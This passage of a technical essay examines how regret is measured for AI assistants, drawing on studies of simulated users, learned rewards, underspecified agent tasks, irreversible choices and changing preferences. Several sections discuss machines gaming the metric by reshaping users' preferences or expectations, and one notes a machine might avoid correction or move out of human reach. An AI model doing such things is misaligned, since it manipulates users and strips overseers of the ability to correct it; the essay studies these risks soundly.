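The robot that assumed a greedy human was the safest choice. It helped every human except the Gittins learner, who hardly needed help. If the six strategies were equally common, it would also have the highest average gain, 0.72. So the full table is useful for choosing an assistant as well as for finding faults.

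Fern and colleagues had a milder version of the problem in a game where an assistant opens doors for a player. They simulated players with policies learned from real participants, and the assistant planned with those same policies. Planning further ahead raised the share of actions saved from 54% to 62%. They call this unsurprising in hindsight, since the assistant had an exact model of the simulated player. The gain might well be smaller with real people.

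A simulated human can also be too skilled. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, using eight different models of the human builder. Two of these models planned only for the highest reward. Working alone, they finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real participants finished 25%. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested every assistant with every model, the assistants trained with these two did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of people, and these models also built at close to human speed.

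Language models now often play the user in tests of other language models. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on customer service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents looked worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with real people in four countries. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong. Such a test would probably underestimate the regret of an assistant that is bad at finding out what people want.

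### Scoring with a learned reward

An evaluator who doesn't know the users' true objective may estimate regret using a model of that objective, trained on ratings or past choices. The estimate can be completely wrong even when the model's average error is very low.

Suppose the taxi can again take route C, which costs the cautious passenger 60, compared with 50 for A and 40 for B. Someone trains a cost model on records of past trips, only 1% of which used C. The model predicts the costs of A and B exactly but estimates the cost of C as 30, so its average error over the records is just 0.3.

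A car that minimises the learned cost takes C on every trip, for a true regret of 20. If the evaluator also uses the learned model, the benchmark takes C as well, so the shared mistake cancels out and the measured regret is 0.

Testing the model on more of the old records would hardly help, because few of those trips used route C. The evaluator needs new judgments of what the tested machine and the benchmark do. A few cautious passengers could reveal the error after riding route C.

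Language models that stand in for human judges raise a similar concern. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also reports that these models often gave more favourable ratings than people did. Regret would not change if a judge raised every rating by the same amount, but it would be distorted if the judge gave extra credit for particular behaviour, such as a confident tone.

### Trials with real people

Experimenters cannot directly observe a real person's type, so they usually assign the person a goal and do not tell the assistant what it is. They can also use records of what the person eventually chose.

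| Trial | How the goal is known | Result with the assistant | Result with an omniscient assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, 12 people | Assigned | 55% or 51% of actions saved | 78% saved |
| Kitchen, 12 people | Assigned | 64% or 54% of actions saved | Not reported |
| Folders, 810 logged requests | Recorded destination | 1.23 clicks per request | 0 clicks |
| Minecraft, 16 people | Assigned | Fewer actions than alone, helpfulness rated 3.1 out of 5 | Not reported |

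Fern and colleagues ran the first three trials, testing two versions of the assistant with people in both games. In the doors game, a participant had to fetch an object such as wood or gold from a grid of 49 squares. The percentages compare the number of actions the participant took with the fewest possible without help. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%.

Fern and colleagues report how much effort each assistant saved in this game, and we can calculate regret by subtracting that from what an omniscient assistant would save. Regret is 23 percentage points for the better assistant and 27 for the other. Some of this is unavoidable, but planning further ahead saved simulated players another 8 points, which suggests that at least that much was avoidable.

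The gap also depends on which actions are counted. The omniscient assistant saves only 78% because the player always has to open the first door. If we leave out that first action, the omniscient assistant saves 100% and the real assistants saved 65%, so the gap grows to 35 points.

In the kitchen game, participants cooked one of eight dishes while the assistant fetched and mixed ingredients. This trial measured only how much effort the assistant saved. Participants took 1,175 actions with the better assistant instead of 3,188, but we can't tell how close that is to the best possible result.

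The folder test measured regret, although Fern and colleagues don't present it that way. Their assistant recommends three folders and opens the first. An omniscient assistant would always open the right one, so every click by the user is regret. Their assistant required an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for an existing recommendation system and 2.6 for the Windows default. The test used real destinations but simulated the user's clicks, because the records couldn't show how people would have reacted to different recommendations. The simulated user accepted any recommendation that shortened the path.

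In the Minecraft study, each participant built a randomly chosen house that the assistant had never seen, once for practice and then four more times. Those four builds were in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. The random order matters because people get faster as they repeat a house. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

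Laidlaw and colleagues measured effort and opinion, not regret. Like the assistant, the expert couldn't see the plan of the house, so the expert's higher rating suggests that the assistant could have made better use of the same information. But the ratings don't measure value by the game's own criterion, so the difference of 0.9 is not an amount of avoidable regret.

The game's reward would be a poor measure of this kind of help because it gives one point for each correct change to the building, whoever makes it. In simulation, the assistant cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179, while the share of the house completed rose only from 90.0% to 92.6%. Regret measured by that reward would mostly leave out the work the assistant saved the user, except to the extent that discounting favors faster building. To count that work, an evaluator has to assign a value to the user's effort.

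Assigning a goal fixes only part of a person's type. Some participants in the doors game always took their preferred path regardless of what the assistant did, and participants liked being able to take indirect paths. Measuring regret by counting actions treats these detours as losses, although the participants may have valued the freedom to take them. An experimenter also can't assign a degree of risk aversion by telling someone to be cautious. Paying participants according to a formula would come closer, but it would test how well the machine serves the formula, not the person's own attitude to risk.

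### Language models that learn the request piece by piece

Tests of language models often compare a model's performance on a complete request with its performance on an incomplete one. The researchers describe the gap as lost performance, not regret, but the calculation is similar, with the same model's performance on the full request as the benchmark.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages how many snowballs Jay makes per hour, how many melt and how many are needed. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than with the full instruction. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list,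 they performed 95% as well as with the full instruction, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

Scores varied widely between runs of the same instruction. The score in a good run fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers.

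By the last message, the model has all the information in the full instruction. An assistant that waited until then to answer could in principle match the score it gets with the full instruction, so nearly all of this gap is avoidable. The test also somewhat favors the conversations, because a conversation counts as a success if any answer is right, while the full instruction allows only one attempt.

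*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on four kinds of task and revealed the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5%, compared with about 91% with full instructions. (The paper reports the second average as 92.7%, but the four scores behind it average 91.1%.) Adding a second model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request, using rules learned from earlier failures, raised the average to 72.6%, so at least 24 points of the loss were avoidable.

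Liu and colleagues argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation leaves the user's intention ambiguous. That may be true of many real conversations, but in this test the messages together contain the whole instruction. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a request split across several messages as they would to the same request in one message. The models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance, which is strong evidence that training can remove most of the loss.

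A small gap doesn't mean the user got good service, because the full-instruction score is not the best possible score. On Laban and Hayashi's programming tasks, GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6%, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B fell from 27.4% to 21.7%.

| Model | Shortfall from 100%, pieces | Already present with full instruction | Added by receiving pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 3.4 | 24.0 |
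| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 72.6 | 5.7 |

GPT-4.1's gap is four times as large, although the model solved more than three times as many tasks. An evaluator should therefore report the full-instruction score next to the gap.

The "full" request may also be incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) examined the 113 coding tasks in DeepSWE and found that 29 left out a requirement that most otherwise successful attempts failed to meet. In two cases it examined closely, the prompt had two reasonable readings, and the reference solution followed one. A model that picks the other reading can lose marks even with the "full" prompt, which makes the measured gap too small.

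### When the missing information never arrives

In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues published *AM-Bench*, a larger test of agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools). They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either unclear or missing. They ran each version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. They compared every run of an incomplete version with runs of the complete version of the same task, using the same model and harness.

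Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with a complete request. The table shows their success rate with incomplete requests, and an estimate of what that rate would have been if someone had answered their questions.

| Part affected | Unclear | Unclear, with answers | Missing | Missing, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
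| Constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask a sensible one usually counted as a failure. The estimates replace the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the average result of its matched complete runs. This assumes that an answer would have supplied all the missing information.

By this estimate, agents would do better when the goal is missing than when it is unclear, although their observed success was lower when it was missing. An agent is more likely to ask when the request gives no goal and to guess when the goal is vague.

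Agents scored zero when the request left out constraints. They completed 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with a complete request, but broke a rule every time. Part of the 76.5-point gap was unavoidable because nobody had told them the rule. The size of that part depends on whether a careful agent would have suspected a restriction and asked about it, which success rates alone don't show.

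Incomplete requests can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success with complete requests but came fourth and fifth of five on average across the incomplete ones.

In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On 100 tasks that require several online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% when it could not ask questions, 78% when it could, and 100% when given the original, complete requests. A task counted as a success if any of three attempts worked.

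The 100% baseline is probably too high, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had solved, and all three have a baseline of exactly 100%. Two models not used for selection scored 87% and 93%. On software tasks selected in a similar way, even the models used for selection had baselines of only 88–96%, presumably because they attempted the tasks again.

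On those software tasks, GPT-5.2 reached 91% with an incomplete request and a user it could question, and 88% with the complete request. The two figures cover different mixes of tasks (the 100 incomplete requests were drawn from 75 originals), and the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points. The gap of −3 points therefore doesn't show that the agent did better by starting with less information.

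Questions also take up the user's time. On the online-tool tasks, access to the user raised GPT-5.2's success by 32 points and Opus 4.5's by 31, but GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run, while Opus 4.5 asked about 0.8. If we deducted 5 points per question for the user's time, the net gain would be about 24 points for GPT-5.2 and 27 for Opus 4.5. Pu and colleagues leave the size of such a deduction to later work.

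The simulated user is a source of error here because it affects only the agent that has to ask questions, not the one given the complete request. If the simulated user answers more helpfully than real people would, the measured gap between the two agents is too small, and nothing in the benchmark offsets this.

Success rates also treat all failures alike. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) keeps the correct action fixed and varies how clearly an instruction for managing computer systems states what to do and which system to change. It counts actions on the wrong target separately from actions that go too far, and records whether an agent that did nothing had asked a question, refused or put the task off. To turn such counts into regret, an evaluator has to decide how much worse it is to delete the wrong database than to ask which one the user meant.

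## When low regret does not mean the user was well served

A correct regret figure can make a bad assistant look good. In the simplest case, average regret is low even though the assistant serves some users badly every time.

### A user who cannot get what they want

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a robot that fails some users whatever they do. A human and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more, starting with the human. The human wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

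The robot reads the human's move literally, as if the human were building alone. Somebody who wanted the wide shape would then always put a block at the side, while somebody who wanted the tall one would be equally likely to use the side or the top. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, a block at the side raises it to

b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It assumes a perfectly rational human, so clearer thinking by the human cannot raise it, and it is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. A robot that starts with a belief of more than 2/3 in the tall shape therefore builds that shape wherever the human puts a block. If the human puts it at the side, the robot still believes the tall shape is more likely and puts its own block on top. If the human puts it on top, the robot becomes certain that the human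 wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side.

Suppose one user in ten wants the wide shape, the robot's prior matches this, and the wrong shape gives a regret of 1. Average regret is 0.1, because nine users in ten get what they want. The remaining user gets the wrong shape, and will get it again in every later game if the robot starts from the same prior. A robot that failed each user in one game out of ten would have the same average.

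Separating avoidable from unavoidable regret doesn't expose the problem. If people build as if they were alone, the tall shape still has a probability of 0.82 after a person places a block at the side, so no robot with the same information could do better on average. The whole regret of 0.1 therefore counts as unavoidable, although the person and the robot could avoid it by communicating differently.

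Regret for each type of user would show who loses, but not whether they could have avoided the loss by acting differently. To find out, an evaluator can keep the robot's policy fixed, let each simulated user play the best reply to it, and report the regret that remains. Here the user who wants the wide shape still has a regret of 1, so teaching them to use the robot differently would not help. If the remaining regret were zero, such teaching might be enough.

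In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy, the human chooses actions that inform the robot, and the robot interprets them as informative. They begin with a human who expects a literal robot to make occasional mistakes. With b = 0.1 and the error level used in most of their tests, such a robot would spoil the tall shape 22% of the time after a block at the side, but only 12% of the time after a block on top. People who want the tall shape should therefore use the top, while those who want the wide shape should use the side, since a block on top would ruin it. A robot that follows this reasoning takes a block at the side as a request for the wide shape. Using the top doesn't hinder people who want the tall shape, because a block there is as useful to them as one at the side.

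One round of this reasoning produces the best possible joint policy if every goal has signals that no other goal shares and the human can send them without any loss. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac provide a fast algorithm for checking both conditions, which an evaluator could use to find out whether a pair could have served everybody. The proof also assumes that the human is almost perfectly rational. The fewer mistakes the imagined robot makes, the less anyone gains by choosing the top over the side, so a slightly careless person might not bother.

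The tests, which involved no people, calculated each robot's belief after a block at the side for many priors and degrees of human rationality. The literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the other robot's belief approached certainty as the human became more rational, even from a prior of 1%.

Real users may not know the code. If everyone kept building as if alone, half of those who wanted the tall shape would put a block at the side, and the new robot would build the wide shape for them. Average regret would rise from 0.1 to 0.45. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by noting that their robot gives people more control even if it misjudges how they behave. That is true here, because anyone who learns the code can get either shape, but an evaluator should report both how untrained users do and how they could do if they learned the code.

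### Losses that no later instruction can repair

Some mistakes, unlike building the wrong shape, can't be undone. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies such mistakes in a delayed-specification assistance game. The machine starts with only a prior over objectives. At a random time t, the human states the true objective in full, and the machine pursues it perfectly from then on. Before t, the machine cannot learn about the objective, and its actions don't affect when the human speaks.

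They prove that the machine's expected value is the sum of two parts, with later rewards discounted:

average reward before t + average, over objectives, of the best value still achievable at t.

Suppose a kitchen assistant has enough vegetables for only one dish, and the user will ask for either soup or salad in an hour. The right dish is worth 10, plus 1 if the assistant started early. If 95% of users want soup, making soup at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, while waiting has a value of 10. An assistant that knew the request in advance would achieve a value of 11.

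| Assistant | Regret, wants soup (95%) | Regret, wants salad (5%) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes soup at once | 0 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Waits for the request | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Making soup at once has the lower average regret, but the user who wants salad gets nothing, even if they clearly ask for it an hour later. If the assistant waits, no user loses more than 1.

To detect such losses, an evaluator can tell the machine the true objective partway through a test and keep measuring. If the machine can undo its earlier mistakes, it stops adding regret once it has done so. Otherwise, it keeps falling short even though it now knows exactly what to do. Alongside regret, the evaluator should report the best value still achievable for each type at the moment of correction.

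Turner and colleagues ran a test of this kind in two small grid worlds, revealing the objective after 10 of 20 steps. One agent aimed only for a goal square. The other was also penalized for changing its ability to pursue 20 randomly generated objectives, which encouraged it to keep its options open. The side effect to avoid was irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner in one world and bumping into a pacing person in the other.

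On 1,000 random objectives that neither agent had seen, the option-preserving agent did better on 78% in the crate world but only 49% in the other world. It did better on average in both, because some of its wins were very large. Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the result was weaker in the second world. Perhaps bumping into somebody rules out fewer later options than wedging a crate in a corner.

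Keeping options open helps less with a worst-case guarantee. Worst-case proportional regret is at least 50% for users with opposite preferences. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that correcting the machine later does not remove this minimum if the machine must make an irreversible choice first.

Suppose a machine must choose between two one-way doors, one leading to a single room and the other to a corridor with 100 rooms. Each of 101 possible users wants a different room and cares about nothing else, and the machine learns which room its user wants only after going through a door. Choosing the corridor fails one of these users, while choosing the single room fails 100. Both choices have a worst-case proportional regret of 100%, because each gives at least one user the worst possible outcome. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst case to 50% in expectation,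 but would fail half of the users on average. Turner concludes that worst-case regret is too strict a target in worlds with irreversible choices, and uses averages over objectives instead.

The result depends on what the machine can't do. It has to choose before it has any evidence, it can't wait, and the set of possible users includes people who want incompatible things. If the machine can always return to its starting point within k steps, and the human corrects it after t steps, Turner proves a much better guarantee:

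worst-case proportional regret ≤ 1 − γ^(t+k),

where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With correction after ten steps and a return journey of at most five, this is 14% for γ = 0.99 and 79% for γ = 0.9.

If later steps count as much as earlier ones and the machine can get from any state to any other, worst-case regret is zero whatever the machine does before correction. This zero can also mislead, because it is an average over an endless future, on which any finite delay has no effect. A machine that wasted a user's first ten years would score as well as one that helped from the start, so an evaluator should also report how long the user waited for proper help.

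All of these guarantees assume perfect correction, which Turner calls optimistic. A real machine might avoid correction or move out of the human's reach. Turner and colleagues add that rewarding a machine for its own ability to pursue many objectives could give it a reason to do so. Preserving options does not help the user if the user can no longer ask for them.

### Users outside the assumed set

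An evaluator can calculate regret only for the types on the list. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty over objectives is hard to specify, and the prior leaves out any type that nobody thought of.

Suppose a cautious taxi passenger also gets carsick, and the bends on route B add 20 to its cost, raising it to 60, while A still costs 50. The car models only risk aversion. It proposes B, and when the passenger overrides it for a penalty of 1, the car infers that the passenger is bold.

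On the next trip, the car chooses between A and a straight road with the same mean and variance as B. The straight road would give the passenger a loss of 40. The car takes A, which leaves the passenger 10 worse off. An evaluator who relies on the car's estimate of the passenger's type will record zero regret, because A is the best route for a bold passenger. An evaluator who simulates only bold and cautious passengers will also miss the problem, because this passenger is neither.

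A single override does not reveal the problem, since a bold passenger would have done the same. But if the passenger overrides the car again on the second trip, no degree of risk aversion explains both choices. With a penalty of 1, choosing A over B implies a θ below 0.013, and choosing the straight road over A implies a θ above 0.02. An evaluator can look for such misfits by calculating how probable each user's actions are under the type that fits them best, and reporting the share of users whom no type fits well. One odd action may be a slip, so repeated misfits are stronger evidence. Some passengers will put up with the wrong route and never override, so it is also worth asking people whether the assistant did what they wanted.

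Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not analyze actions that suit neither shape, such as placing a block far from the others. They expect that a robot seeing such an action would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This is a useful safeguard, but a test doesn't reward it if every simulated human wants one of the two shapes. The evaluator could add a few users who want something else and check whether the robot stops or carries on with the wrong shape.

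Testing on objectives that the designers didn't use, as Turner and colleagues did, reduces but doesn't remove the risk of leaving out some users' objectives. Their test objectives can give any value to any state of the world, but they can't represent a user who cares how the machine reached that state unless the state includes a record of the steps it took.

Including every conceivable preference doesn't solve the problem either. Such a set includes users with opposite preferences, so the 50% minimum applies to any machine that has a real choice to make and can't learn more, which makes the figure nearly useless for comparing machines. The evaluator therefore has to leave some people out of the list of types, and should say which.

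### When the user's preferences change

Regret also assumes that the user's type stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study users whose preferences change, sometimes because of what the machine does. In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and values seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values seeing them at +100.

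Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob in either state of mind, and the assistant acts ten times. The regret of each policy depends on which of Bob's preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Regret of always showing the theories | Regret of never showing them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's preferences at each moment | 0 | 800 |
| Bob's final preferences | 0 | 1,000 |

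The 800 comes from one loss of 100, before Bob changes, followed by nine gains of 100. By two of the three standards, the assistant that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist has no regret. Carroll and colleagues argue that these two standards are close to ones already in use. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks score each item by the user's preferences at that moment, and training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles scoring by final preferences.

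Original preferences can be a poor guide too. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, his original preferences would favour keeping him that way. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served Derek's original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

The numbers alone can't show which preferences should take priority. The same figures could describe a student who dreads a subject and comes to love it, and most people would approve of the influence in that case.

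Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the user that could come about likes it at least as much as the machine doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the standard would often favor inaction in real situations. That would be a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy program, since people use these partly to change.

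A longer test doesn't guarantee that low regret means the user was well served. Clickbait may look good in a short test because the test ends before users lose trust in it. But a longer test also increases the reward a system can gain by changing the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems where preferences can change only once and permanently, maximising momentary satisfaction over a long enough period always favours making the change if the changed user can be given a higher average reward.

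Mathematical guarantees of low regret may not cover an assistant that changes what its users want. The guarantees in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, for example, require preferences that don't react to earlier rounds, and such an assistant breaks this condition. The possible loss grows with the size of the panel. An adversary who reacts to the players can force an average regret of 1/6 per round with two buttons, and about 0.41 with ten buttons and more than ten drinks.

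Carroll and colleagues say that a machine influences its user if the user's preferences would have developed differently with a machine that did nothing. An evaluator could measure this influence in a trial by giving some people the assistant and others none, and asking both groups about their preferences before and after. Both groups need the same questions because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, the way people are asked can shape what they prefer.

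Besides this shift, Kanwal and Tran would measure reflective endorsement, meaning whether the person the user has become supports the whole course of events or would rather have had some readily available alternative. The converted Bob would probably endorse his conversion, so endorsement alone isn't enough. Limiting how far preferences may move isn't enough either, because it would treat good teaching and manipulation alike. An evaluator should report both the shift and the endorsement, along with the regret by original, momentary and final preferences.

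Satisfaction scores can also mislead. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) note in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that people judge results against their expectations, so a machine can please someone by exceeding low ones. It might therefore raise its ratings by teaching users to expect less. Tsoi and colleagues want machines to model and deliberately shape the user's trust and expectations, but accept that a machine able to do this for the user's benefit could also manipulate the user. As one safeguard, they suggest limiting how quickly a machine may change a user's trust.

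### Is the objective at fault, or regret?

A defender of regret can reply that the subtraction was right in all of these cases and that somebody gave it the wrong inputs. This defence works well for the block-building robot, where each user's regret was correct and only the average hid the user who always lost. It also works for the kitchen assistant, whose regret with the salad-lover was 11 from the start.

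Regret is less useful in the case of the carsick passenger. It would have measured the loss correctly if the evaluator had known about the carsickness. But the calculation takes the criterion attributed to the passenger as given, so it can't show that the criterion is wrong. Evidence of that has to come from overrides, complaints or interviews.

The defence is weaker still when the user's preferences change. Regret compares two possible histories by the user's true criterion, and Bob has a different criterion in each. Treating Bob's preferences as part of the changing state of the world makes the model more accurate, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle which preferences to judge the histories by. Knowing exactly how his preferences would develop wouldn't settle it either. Somebody has to make that moral choice before regret can be calculated. The same is true of any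 other measure of how well a machine serves its user, so this is no reason to replace regret with average reward or satisfaction.

However, regret has a weakness of its own, because a machine can lower it by changing the benchmark. Suppose a taxi always takes route B and talks its bold passengers into a risk aversion of θ = 1/60, at which both routes are equally good. When regret is measured by their new preferences, it falls from 2 to 0, but the cost of their journey rises from 36 to 36.7 and the cost of their best route rises from 34 to 36.7. An evaluator who reports only regret would record an improvement, so evaluators should also report the achieved value and the benchmark.
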